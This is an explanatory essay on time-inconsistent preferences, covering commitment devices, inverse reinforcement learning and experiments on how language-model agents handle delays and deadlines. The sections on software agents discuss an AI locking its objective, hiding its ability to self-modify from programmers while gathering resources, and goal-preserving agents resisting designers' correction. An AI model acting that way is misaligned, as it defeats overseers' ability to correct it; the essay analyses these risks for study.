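Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to carry out a plan that one no longer prefers. In the three-step example, the case for sophisticated choice starts at the second step, when the agent already has the first reward and cannot change it. By its present weights, taking the 3 is worth 9 and waiting is worth 6, so waiting would mean acting on weights it no longer has. The first self should therefore treat the second self's choice as a fact about the world and pick the best outcome possible given that choice. Ekeland and Lazrak make a similar point about successive governments. A government that cannot bind its successors cannot implement a plan they will want to change, whereas an equilibrium "at least stands a chance of being implemented".

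The argument for resolute choice is that it produces better results. Sophisticated planning gives the first self 8 and the second self 0. Resolute planning gives them 9 and 6, so each self does better by its own weights. The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, whose views the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, hold that being rational means following the way of deliberating that best serves one's concerns. Always choosing the best remaining action is one way of deliberating, but in some situations it serves those concerns badly.

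A critic can reply that the second self would do even better if the first self trusted it to wait and it then took the 3. The gain from being trusted gives the second self a reason to want the first self to continue, but it is not obviously a reason to wait once the first self has done so. Gauthier and McClennen would answer that an agent disposed to break its word to itself could not have counted on waiting, and so would have had to settle for stopping. They and the critic disagree about whether that fact still gives the agent a reason to wait after the first choice has been made.

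Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle isolates this question. A billionaire will pay someone a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a toxin in the afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day, and they keep the money whether or not they drink it. A person who always chooses the best remaining action knows that they will not drink, so they cannot form the intention and do not get the money. Gauthier and McClennen accept that a rational person would form the intention and then drink. Many philosophers think this refutes their view, because by the afternoon drinking the toxin would only make the person ill.

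Resoluteness also cannot always be defended by its results. Suppose the agent in the three-step example could not stop at the first step. A resolute planner would still wait, for a total of 9 by the earlier weights and 6 by the later ones. The other planners would take the 3, for totals of 5 and 9. Neither outcome is better for both selves, so resoluteness would only give the earlier weights priority and would need some other defence. Pitis's complaint about a "first period dictatorship" applies here too.

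Michael Bratman defends a more moderate resoluteness. He holds that a rational planner has some reason to keep to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it, and should consider how they will view it once it is complete. The retirement saver should keep to the plan because they will regret repeatedly giving in. By the same test, an agent that takes the 3 may well regret it at the third step, when it has nothing and could have had 3. A person with a million dollars in the bank would hardly regret not drinking the toxin. Bratman's condition can therefore support resisting temptation without requiring anyone to drink the toxin. In later work he suggests that a person facing temptation may be under rational pressure to change their present preferences, so that keeping to the plan would no longer go against what they want.

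Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that resoluteness is needed to resist temptation. Someone who surfs the web during a break from writing a memo never spoils the memo by surfing for one more second, but will spoil it by surfing for long enough. They have to stop in time, but not necessarily at a moment fixed in advance. On this view, a person with a worthwhile project is permitted to do something other than what would be best at that moment, and a rational person does so often enough to finish. The argument works well for projects made up of many small steps, none of them essential, but it helps less in the three-step example, where a single choice decides the outcome.

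### What an observer can infer

A person's choices may not reveal how they discount. Skalse and Abate describe a gym where joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit, which comes one step after exercising, has a reward of 30. A reward t steps away is weighted by 1/(1 + t). At the start, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, but once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. A resolute person joins and exercises, a naive one joins and goes home, and a sophisticated one never joins. An observer who knew these numbers could tell the three apart, but one who didn't might conclude that the person who never joins dislikes exercise, or that the one who joins and goes home enjoys being a member.

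This problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour. These methods usually assume that the agent discounts exponentially, although psychologists find that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Skalse and Abate ask how much could be inferred from unlimited data if the agent's discount function were known, along with whether the agent was naive or sophisticated. They assume that the agent sometimes errs but chooses better actions more often, so its choice frequencies show how much better one action is than another.

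Even this ideal observer cannot recover the rewards in full. Suppose someone gives tomorrow half the weight of today and skips a workout often enough to show that they value it at −1. The workout might cost 6 today and bring 10 tomorrow, or it might cost 1 and bring nothing. Both give −1, so the behaviour is the same. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the workout would be worth 3 in the first case and −1 in the second. An assistant meant to help this person act without their bias could not tell whether to encourage them to exercise.

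Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity is nearly universal. It arises in any task that is sure to end and in which the agent has at least some influence over what happens next. Whatever the true rewards are, other rewards produce the same behaviour under the agent's own discounting but different behaviour under any discount function that weights the next step differently. The observer can still predict what the agent will do under its present discounting in the same environment.

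Their theorems take the discount function as known, and inferring it from behaviour is harder still. A value of −1 for the workout could mean that the person gives tomorrow half weight and faces a cost of 6 today for a benefit of 10 tomorrow (0.5 × 10 − 6), or that they give tomorrow a weight of 0.9 and face a cost of 10 for the same benefit (0.9 × 10 − 10). More generally, for any discount function, an observer can work backwards from the end of a task and choose rewards that reproduce a naive or sophisticated agent's choice frequencies. An observer who watches the agent in one environment therefore cannot identify its discounting without other information about the rewards.

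Experimenters usually get around this by offering sums of money on stated dates and assuming that a dollar is worth the same to the person on each date. They can also ask for a plan in advance and compare it with what the person later does. This can expose a naive planner but not a sophisticated one, whose plans already allow for the disagreement. A sophisticated planner is easier to recognise when it can pay to bind its later self, since a naive planner sees no need to.

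## Commitment devices

A sophisticated planner can sometimes change what its later selves are able or willing to do, instead of only planning around them. A commitment device is an arrangement made now that removes or penalises a choice the agent would otherwise make later. Strotz begins his 1955 paper with lines from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus tells his crew to tie him up, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The ropes remove an option and the crew enforces the arrangement, but Odysseus can't move even if he has a good reason to. Strotz chose to have his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on the earlier payments.

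### What a device is worth

In Lattimore and Hutter's three-step example, a sophisticated planner stops at once for a total worth 8. It would prefer a plan worth 9, but its second self would abandon that plan by taking a reward of 3 early. A device that kept the second self from taking the 3 would therefore be worth up to 1 to the first self. Since the first self gives first-step rewards a weight of 2, it would give up at most half a unit of reward at the first step to get the device.

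A naive planner would give up nothing for the device, because it already expects to get 9. Without the device it ends up with 5, so it would gain more from it than the sophisticated planner does.

The second self is also better off if the agent continues under the device than if the agent stops, getting 6 by its own weights instead of 0. But once the agent has continued, the second self would rather have 9, and would give up as much as 1 unit of second-step reward to be released, so the enforcer must be someone it cannot bribe or persuade.

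A penalty of more than 1 unit for taking the reward of 3, applied at the second step, is enough to make the second self wait. A penalty applied at the third step must exceed 3 units, because the second self gives that step only a third of the weight. A large enough penalty doesn't reduce the agent's reward, because the second self waits and never incurs it.

Strotz thought that people would commit themselves far more often if they were certain of their future tastes and opportunities. Suppose the reward at the third step fails to arrive with probability p, and the second self finds out before it chooses. The table compares three devices, ignoring any setup fee.

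| Device | Rewards after bad news | Worth to the first self after bad news | Better than stopping if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the option of taking the 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 1/6 |
| Charge a penalty of just over 1 for taking it | 1, about 2, 0 | about 4 | about 1/5 |
| Let a trustee with the first self's weights choose | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 1/4 |

With deletion, for example, continuing is worth 9(1 − p) + 3p, which exceeds 8 only if p is below 1/6. The trustee does best because it overrules the second self's weights but can still act on what the second self has learned. Strotz mentions firms that manage money for actors and other high earners as an example of delegation.

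### Removing options from a task

Kleinberg and Oren use their task graphs to show how removing an option can help a present-biased agent finish. In their example, a student has three weeks to complete two small projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one project and 9 with two. Passing the course is worth 16 units. When planning, the student multiplies the effort of later weeks and the reward by 1/2.

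The student first plans to do one project in the second week and one in the third. In the second week, that plan seems to take 4 + 2 = 6 units of effort, while leaving both projects to the last week seems to take 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so the student postpones. In the last week, the two projects take 9 units of effort and the reward counts for only 8, so the student drops out. If the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week, the student cannot postpone both and finishes them.

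A fine charged on the spot would also work if it were larger than 0.5. With a fine of 0.3, the student would still postpone, and would then pay the fine and drop out.

A sophisticated student would not need this deadline. In the second week, they would foresee that postponing the first project would lead them to drop out, so they would do it at once. The deadline helps only students who see no need for it, so the instructor has to impose it.

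An agent may need an option that it never takes in order to reach its goal. Kleinberg and Oren describe someone who takes up the violin hoping to become a concert player, finds the serious training too hard, and carries on as an amateur. Suppose the learner counts later costs and the final reward at half their value, so that a reward of 40 counts as 20. The first lessons cost 7, after which the serious route costs 20 and then 4, and the amateur route costs 10 and then 18. At the start, the serious route appears to cost 19 in total and the amateur route 21, so the learner begins only because the serious route is available. At the fork, the serious route appears to cost 22, and the learner would give up if it were the only one. The amateur route now appears to cost 19, so the learner switches to it and finishes, for a real cost of 35.

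This makes it hard to choose which options to remove. The designer can check a proposed set of removals by simulating the agent step by step, but Tang and colleagues proved that finding a set that works is NP-hard, so a fast method for every task graph would also solve many other problems for which no fast method is known. They proved this by translating a logic puzzle into a task where, at each stage, the agent stays on the main route only if some side route looks good enough to keep it going but not good enough to follow. One removal can change the side routes at many stages, so the designer cannot choose the removals for each stage separately.

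In *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents*, Albers and Kraft (2016) studied how to find the smallest reward that gets an agent to the goal when parts of the graph can be removed. They showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of √n/4 of the smallest reward for a graph with n nodes. Their own algorithm guarantees a factor of 1 + √n. With 400 nodes, these factors are 5 and 21.

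The problem is still manageable when the designer may remove only a few links. *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (2024) notes that the designer can try every combination of at most k links. In a graph with 100 links, this takes about 167,000 simulations for k = 3, but about 19 trillion for k = 10. The problem is also easier if the graph has few alternative routes, because there are then few places where the agent could change its mind.

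### Intermediate rewards and smaller steps

The instructor could instead pay the student a bonus for finishing the first project by the second week. The student counts the bonus at half its value, so it must be worth more than 1. Tang and colleagues proved that finding the cheapest set of such rewards is also NP-hard, whether or not the designer may offer rewards that the agent will never collect. Albers and Kraft found that the problem remains hard if the designer has no money to pay out and must motivate the agent entirely with rewards it won't collect. Kleinberg and Oren call such schemes "exploitive".

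Dividing a task into steps can help more people finish it without any extra reward. Kleinberg and Oren consider a population whose values of β are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a task takes 75 units of effort and its reward is worth 100, only the 25% with β of at least 0.75 will do it as a single step. If the designer splits it into steps of 25 and then 50, the 50% with β of at least 0.5 will finish. In general, the best division into k steps gives a completion rate of (1 − c/r)^(1/k), where c is the total effort and r the reward, so 71% would finish this task with four steps. Nobody wastes effort, because anyone willing to take the first step is also willing to take the rest.

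### A savings experiment

In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) tested whether people choose devices that work for them. She recruited 913 people in low- and middle-income areas near two branches of a rural bank in the Philippines. Each had a large expense coming up, such as school fees or house repairs. Bank staff helped them make a savings plan and gave them an ordinary account containing 100 pesos, about $2.40.

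The experiment then randomly divided participants into three groups. Half could open an account that committed them to regular deposits. Those who opened one chose their own penalty for default, which went to charity. A quarter could open an account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a chosen date or amount. The rest received no further offer. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, the bank closed a deposit account if the client fell more than two deposits behind, and returned the savings minus the penalty.

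| | Regular deposits | Blocked withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the account | 27% | 42% |
| Extra bank savings per person offered it | 429 pesos | 148 pesos |
| Clients who did not follow through | 55% defaulted | 79% made no deposit after the opening balance |

People who received neither offer saved an average of 27 pesos by their goal date, about 130 days later. Offering the deposit account therefore raised average savings a great deal, even counting those who declined it. But most people who opened an account defaulted and lost 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

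John explains this with a model in which people underestimate their bias, and being partly aware of it can be worse than being unaware. Suppose that saving 60 pesos now brings a benefit of 100 later. A person with a β of 0.5 counts that benefit as 50, so they need a penalty of at least 10 to save. If they believe their β is 0.55, they choose a penalty of 5, fail to save and lose the 5. If they believe it is 0.6 or more, they choose no penalty, so they also fail to save but don't lose any money.

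People who are fully aware of their bias may also decline a commitment contract, because they would owe the penalty even if they failed to save only because they lost their income. Someone with a strong bias would also need a penalty too large to risk.

The data fit this explanation reasonably well. More than half of the defaults came immediately after the account was opened, and most clients either stopped then or completed the plan, which is hard to explain by bad luck alone. Among people with similar measured inconsistency, those who seemed more aware of it accepted the account less often, chose higher penalties and defaulted less. However, John did not assign awareness or penalties at random, so this evidence is weaker than that for the rise in savings. In many of the earlier studies she reviewed, well under half of the people who accepted a device followed through. One exception is a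 workplace trial in which missing a self-chosen target halved the day's earnings. Workers who accepted that contract met their targets 97% of the time.

### When other people foresee the change of plan

A planner may need a commitment device even if its own weights never change. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that would rather nobody built houses on a flood plain. If houses are built there anyway, its best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. If the government could commit to never building dams and levees there, nobody would live on the plain. A law against building houses there has the same effect.

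Their main example is inflation. Suppose unemployment is normally 5%, and each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers it by half a point. The government wants to minimise the sum of unemployment and one sixteenth of the square of inflation. If people expect no inflation, the government's best choice is to create 4%, which lowers unemployment to 3% and the sum from 5 to 4. But 4% is its best choice whatever people expect, so people learn to expect 4%. Unemployment then returns to 5%, and the sum rises to 6. A binding rule of zero inflation would keep the sum at 5.

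Time inconsistency arises here because people act on what they expect the government to do later. By the time it acts, they have already decided, so it no longer has a reason to consider how its policy influenced them. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness is not the cause, since the government takes all future effects of each decision into account. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, so it does not require conflicting interests among citizens. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem does not rule out this problem, because in their model the environment reacts to what the agent has done and not to forecasts of what it will do.

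The device must therefore be visible. The student's deadline would work even if nobody else knew about it, but a rule against building dams keeps people off the flood plain only if they know about the rule. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) apply the same reasoning to software in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. In their example, an AI system promises to reward Alice if she treats it well, but once she has done so, it has no reason to keep the promise. If the system could visibly rewrite its objective so that breaking a promise counted as a large loss, Alice would believe the promise, and the system would do better even by its original objective. They add that the ability to rewrite objectives can undermine trust, since a system that changed its objective once could change it again.

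### How a software agent could bind itself

A program might have commitment devices that people lack. It could edit its own objective or build a successor with instructions to follow the present plan. It could also use up resources before a later self can redirect them, and Strotz describes a human version of this. The oldest of several brothers controls a family estate and knows that control will pass to the next brother when he dies. He can place the estate in an irrevocable trust, or give extra to his favourites while he still controls it.

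Miller and Yampolskiy's *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) focuses on editing the objective. Their agent weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t). On Monday it learns that on Tuesday it can choose between a reward of 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values these at 8 and 10, so it wants to wait, but on Tuesday it values them at 16 and 15, so it takes the 16.

They argue that the agent cannot be content with this. If Monday's self accepted Tuesday's way of weighing the two days, those would already be its own weights, and there would be no inconsistency. It therefore treats its later selves somewhat like other agents whose behaviour it would like to change. The solution they propose is to replace the weights with

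1/(1 + t + m),

where m is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday m is 1, so the two sums are worth 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, and the agent waits.

The new weights are measured from the date of the change, so the agent is consistent by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, even though it doesn't discount exponentially. On the day of the change, tomorrow counts half as much as today, and 99 days later it counts 100/101 as much. An agent can therefore remove its inconsistency by freezing whatever weights it has.

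The outcome depends on which self freezes the weights. If the agent waits until Tuesday, it freezes Tuesday's weights and takes the 16. Each self would rather freeze its own weights than let the next self do so, and the first to freeze them imposes its preferences on all the others.

Freezing has an advantage over ropes and penalties because no later self wants to undo it. The agent can also still respond to news, like the trustee in the table. Using up resources early or giving a successor fixed instructions is cruder. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an agent might reduce its later self's intelligence or information so that the later self would defer to the earlier plan. They note that this is dangerous and works badly if the agent can't foresee most of the situations its later self will face.

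### Whether capable agents would remove their inconsistency

Arguments that AI agents will preserve their objectives do not establish that every sufficiently capable agent will make itself consistent. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their objectives from change, because a changed objective would make their present goals less likely to be achieved. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) similarly proves that a formal agent will not choose to modify its utility function or its discounting.

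If an agent restarts its hyperbolic discount weights from each new present and keeps the same formula, the weights it gives to particular dates change. To protect its present preferences, it has to rewrite the formula. The argument for preserving goals then becomes an argument for self-modification, but only under several conditions.

To commit itself, an agent must foresee that its future self will disagree with it and judge that disagreement by its present standards. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of agent that can rewrite themselves. The first ignores how a rewrite would affect its later actions, so it is indifferent to rewriting and may damage itself by accident. The second judges the future by whatever objective it will have then, so it adopts one that gives every outcome the highest score.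 Only the third, which predicts its later behaviour and judges it by its current objective, reliably keeps that objective. The proof assumes exponential discounting, but the distinction also applies to time-inconsistent agents. A naive agent would see nothing to repair, and an agent that judged by future standards would have no reason to protect its present weights.

The agent must also be able to change how it discounts. Miller and Yampolskiy write the discount function as a formula with a term that the agent can change. If a system's impatience emerged from training and is spread across a neural network, there may be no such term to edit, and the agent would first have to find out how it discounts. The savings experiment suggests what can go wrong if the agent slightly misjudges its own discounting and relies on penalties. Freezing also requires a reliable record of the time since the change.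 Miller and Yampolskiy consider relativity, since an agent travelling near the speed of light would measure less elapsed time than a copy that stayed behind. The agent's creators may also have blocked changes to its objective.

Finally, the benefits of commitment must outweigh its drawbacks. An agent might be directly averse to being modified, or find other ways of binding itself easier. Miller and Yampolskiy add that it might delay rewriting itself to avoid revealing to its programmers that it can, or to use the time to acquire resources instead. In the three-step example, the sophisticated planner gains only 1 from a perfect device, and an agent whose tasks rarely bring its selves into conflict might gain nothing.

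Miller and Yampolskiy also say an objective that emerged unpredictably would almost certainly be inconsistent. That is plausible if its weights depend on delay, but weights fixed to calendar dates are always consistent. Their paper is theoretical and contains no experiments, so it supports the claim that some agents would have a reason to remove their inconsistency, but not a forecast that capable agents will do so.

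### Devices that also block correction

A device that stops an agent's later selves from changing its plan may also stop people from changing it. This is an inference from how the devices work, which Miller and Yampolskiy do not draw. Suppose an agent locks its objective against editing, tells its successor to ignore new instructions, or spends its budget early. If its designers then discover that the objective was wrong, they face the same obstacles as a later self trying to change the plan, even if the agent did not anticipate their intervention and has nothing against them.

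The risk of a commitment device locking in a mistake depends on who enforces it. If the agent's operators hold the key, or act as the trustee for later decisions, they can release the agent when they find a mistake. The agent would then be bound only as firmly as its operators chose, which might not be enough if its earlier self adopted the device to guarantee its later behavior.

Miller and Yampolskiy advise programmers to choose consistent preferences from the start, which would remove this reason for an agent to bind itself. But consistent preferences would not make the agent accept correction. Everitt and colleagues point out that their goal-preserving agent, which discounts exponentially and whose preferences stay consistent over time, would still resist designers who tried to change a badly specified objective.

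## How language-model agents respond to delays, budgets and deadlines

Whether current AI agents have inconsistent preferences is an empirical question. Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, which either answer questions about delayed rewards or work as agents with tools. These experiments measure several different abilities, and a model might have one without another. For example, it might value delayed rewards consistently but fail to notice that time is running out.

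### Sooner and later payments

Psychologists often measure impatience with a questionnaire of 27 choices, such as $31 today or $85 in a week. They fit the answers with a hyperbolic discount, which multiplies the value of a reward t days away by 1/(1 + kt), so a higher k means more impatience. In this example, a person waits for the $85 if their k is below about 0.25.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave the questionnaire to several models. They estimated k at 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and at 0.0016 for a Gemini model, a Claude model and Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.013 for ordinary people. At these rates, $100 in 30 days is worth $72 today to a typical person, $93 to Qwen3-4B and $95 to the other models. The models' discount rates are five to eight times lower than the human rate.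 (The paper's wider range of three to eight seems to include prompts that told the model to answer as a heroin user.) The scoring method assumes hyperbolic discounting, so the low values of k do not show that the models discount hyperbolically.

A second method gave very different results. For each question, the researchers raised or lowered the later payment until the model's choice flipped. Qwen3-4B had a flip point on 26 of the 27 questions, with a median k of 0.018, which makes it slightly less patient than people. Qwen3-8B had a flip point on only 8 questions, with a median k of 0.057.

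Asking Qwen3-4B to reason in writing before it answered made it more impatient. It then had a flip point, a later payment large enough to make it wait, on only 10 questions. On most of the others, it still took the money today when the later payment was 20 times larger. For example, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week because the money would be available immediately. When told to answer as a heroin user, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait when the later payment was $925. It wrote almost the same reasoning both times, and that reasoning supported only taking the $47.

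*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found similarly irregular answers in a larger set of choices between earlier and later payments. A model that discounts sensibly should choose the later payment more often as the premium for waiting rises or the delay shortens. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern, so a single discount rate describes their answers poorly.

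### Payments that arrive after the deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models respect a time horizon set in the prompt. Models chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, between $100,000 and $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts told them to pick the option with the greatest benefit within a stated period. If that period is between one and five years, only the $20,000 can arrive in time. The researchers gave each of 30 models 960 such prompts, with and without a stated period, and varied the wording and the order of the options.

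| Model | Chose the $20,000 when the deadline was 1–5 years | Chose the larger sum with no deadline, when listed second | Chose the larger sum with no deadline, when listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 50% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 92% | 83% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B, chose the payment that could not arrive in time in 47 to 53% of cases. The split was nearly even because the model nearly always picked whichever option came first. When the researchers swapped the order, its answer changed at least 94% of the time. Several frontier models, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5.4, chose the payment that could arrive in time in 95 to 100% of cases.

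The Claude models correctly choose the early payment for any period under ten years and the later one at ten years. The paper attributes this success to a rule of thumb, but a model that reasoned correctly would switch at the same point, because the larger payment always arrives after exactly ten years. Changing that delivery date would distinguish the two explanations. The smaller Claude models provide better evidence of a shortcut, because their answers depended on the order of the options when the period was 20 to 50 years, even though both payments would arrive in time.

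A deadline test cannot reveal a model's own patience, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's results also show. With a deadline between one and five years, it always gave the right answer. Without one, it mostly chose the option listed second. It chose the larger sum 55% of the time, averaged over both orders, but this is mainly an effect of position rather than a moderate preference for waiting. GPT-5.4 responded more sensibly to the amounts. With no deadline, it chose to wait for $100,000 in 62.5% of cases and for $300,000 in all of them.

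### Where one model represents time

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that produce its choices. One method, activation patching, copies internal activity from a run with one prompt into a run with another and measures how much the choice changes. Another trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell short-term from long-term options using only the model's internal activity. The methods agreed on layers 17 to 35 of the network's 36, and the attention component of layer 24 stood out in every method except the probe. The agreement on layer 24 is more informative, because the wider range covers more than half the network.

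The model's internal activity represents deadlines in order, from seconds to centuries. Between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, this graded information becomes a binary signal for either the sooner or the later option. Yet deadlines of one to five years don't affect the model's answers. A probe can therefore detect information about time that has little effect on what the model answers.

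The researchers could also push the model toward long-term or short-term answers by adding a vector to its internal activity. At layer 22, the best setting raised the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4, and stronger settings damaged the text. The vector worked best at layers 19 to 22, although the probe was most accurate at layer 26.

It is less clear whether the vector changes how the model weighs a delayed reward, or only its style or the management practices it recommends. One of the paired examples of short-term and long-term thinking contrasts "Firefighting and troubleshooting" with "Culture-building and capability development", and the paper acknowledges that the vector may capture associated features like these. Its experiments cover only one small model, and each consists of a single exchange.

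### Testing for preference reversals

A questionnaire completed in one sitting cannot show whether a model would later abandon its plan. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct test of dated rewards. It compared 20 models' choices between rewards at near dates with their choices between rewards at distant dates. The average score for hyperbolic discounting was 0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Scores ranged from 0.00 for a very small Llama model to 0.80 for Phi-3.5, and GPT-4o scored 0.22.

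This tests stationarity, not time consistency, as do the million-dollar offers that Fedus and colleagues describe. A test of time consistency would have to take the agent through the intervening period with its memory intact, then offer it the same payments again. It would also need a comparison group that answers twice with no delay, because a language model may give different answers to identical prompts by chance.

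Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, had agents decide repeatedly within one episode. Their task is modeled on the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, the agent can claim 1 point and stop, or wait. If it waits to the end, it gets 2 points. Across eight mostly small or older models, agents claimed early in 14,025 of 84,540 runs, or about 17%. They claimed at the first opportunity in around 6% of runs, so in roughly one run in ten they waited for a while before claiming early.

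Neither exponential nor hyperbolic discounting predicts that an agent will wait at first and then claim before the end, though this looks like a preference reversal. With n steps to go, claiming is worth 1 and waiting to the end is worth 2 times the weight on a delay of n steps. That weight rises as the end approaches, so an agent that finds waiting worthwhile at the first step has even more reason to wait at every later one. Possible explanations for the switch include a bias that varies from step to step, as in Gravin and colleagues' model of procrastination, and randomness in the language model's output.

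*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agents would wait until the end of a task to claim a reward. They claimed early in 24% of runs, and role-play explains much of this. In many runs, the prompt told the agent to act as a child, an adult or an elderly person, or to crave sweets. At any given step, the odds of claiming were 66 times higher for a child persona than for an adult one. When the prompts mentioned neither ages nor cravings, nearly every agent waited to the end. Making agents question themselves before each decision raised the odds of an early claim by 42%.

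### Why a stated choice may not reveal an objective

A model that chooses between $100 and a later payment of $110 in a questionnaire receives neither sum and does not have to wait. It may be predicting what a person would say, applying a textbook rule about interest, or giving the advice that seems most helpful. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model explained its switch to a later payment by stating that its answers reflected "a common pattern in intertemporal choice", and it named hyperbolic discounting. This explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, but it shows that the model can recognize and reproduce typical human answers.

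Details unrelated to the payments can also change a model's apparent patience. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) asked GPT, in 22 languages, to choose between rewards paid at different times. The model was slightly more patient in languages whose grammar marks the future less strongly. Its estimated discount rates imply that it valued a dollar received in a year at about 35 cents in those languages and 32 cents in the others. An agent with one fixed objective would have no reason to discount differently in different languages.

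An agent's working objective is whatever guides its actions during a task. Evidence about it would have to come from choices with consequences inside the task, such as whether a coding agent accepts a quick fix that will cause trouble 50 steps later. A researcher would need to rule out that the agent failed to foresee the trouble. The objective is also hard to infer because, as Skalse and Abate show, different combinations of rewards and discounting can produce the same behaviour.

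### Negotiating against the clock

A negotiator with one message left should accept any offer that is better than no deal, even one it was right to reject earlier. To do this, an agent has to know roughly how much time is left and act on that knowledge.

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, tested how pairs of agents negotiate under a time limit. The agents played a hiring manager and a job candidate who had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree on salary, holidays and other terms. Some possible agreements were better for both sides than others. Each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words a minute, and the agents knew this rule. One group was told only the total time at the start, while the other also saw the remaining seconds at every turn.

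With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the version that ran ChatGPT at the time, pairs of agents told only the total time limit closed 12 of 300 deals (4%), while pairs given a countdown closed 97 (32%). The offers were no more generous with a countdown and the conversations were about the same length, but the odds of acceptance were more than six times higher after allowing for the deadline and the value of the offer. The simulated speaking time did not cause the effect, since without it a countdown still raised the success rate at a 30-second limit from 1% to 84%.

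When Sehgal and colleagues set a limit of five to nine turns instead of a time limit, the same model closed 98 to 100% of deals. The unsuccessful pairs in the timed version had not run short of turns. Pairs who knew only the total time exchanged 6.7 messages on average, more than the five that were enough for a 99% success rate under a turn limit.

The agents may lose track of time, but that cannot be the whole problem. In another condition, each turn carried the message "Deadline approaching-act with urgency" without saying how much time was left, and pairs closed even more deals than with the countdown. The agents also seem to need something to prompt them to accept a deal when time is short. However, the cue appeared from the first turn onwards, so this result does not show that they adapt as time runs out. An agent that hurries throughout will close many deals whether or not it knows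 how much time is left.

In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues tested two other explanations on three models. In one treatment, they repeated the total time at every turn, in case the agents had forgotten it. In the other, they told the agents to work out the elapsed and remaining time before each move. The table shows the change in the share of deals closed, in percentage points, compared with agents who were told the total once. Results varied between batches, so each treatment has its own countdown figure for comparison.

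| Model | Total repeated | Countdown, same batch | Told to track time | Countdown, same batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +7 | +28 | +12 | +27 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | +4 | +21 | +34 | +22 |
| GPT-5-mini | −3 | +9 | −2 | +19 |

Forgetting the deadline therefore explains little of the gap. GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better when told to track the time itself than when shown a countdown, so it could evidently produce a useful estimate. The same instruction made GPT-5-mini's results slightly worse. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that no single cause fits every model.

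The original result also varied widely between models. A countdown raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 45% to 72%, but plain GPT-5.1 went only from 0.3% to 2.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never exceeded 4%. When a model closes almost no deals under any condition, it is impossible to tell from the experiment whether the cause is poor timekeeping or poor negotiating. Extended reasoning could also use up the available time. Qwen3-8B closed 31% of deals without it and none with it, because it produced about 2,500 tokens (words or word fragments) of reasoning before each message. The study has no human comparison, so it does not show whether people without a clock would do better.

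### Working for a requested time

A more practical question for agents that run for hours is whether they can work for as long as a user asks. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including exam questions, programming, office work and machine-learning research. Each task included an instruction to work for the whole of a set period, which ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent attempted each task three times with different periods, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. Agents could check a clock, and nothing forced them to stop at the requested time.

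| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical miss | Increase in running time when the request was 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.9× | 1.9× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.8× | 5.0× |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.2× | 12.1× |

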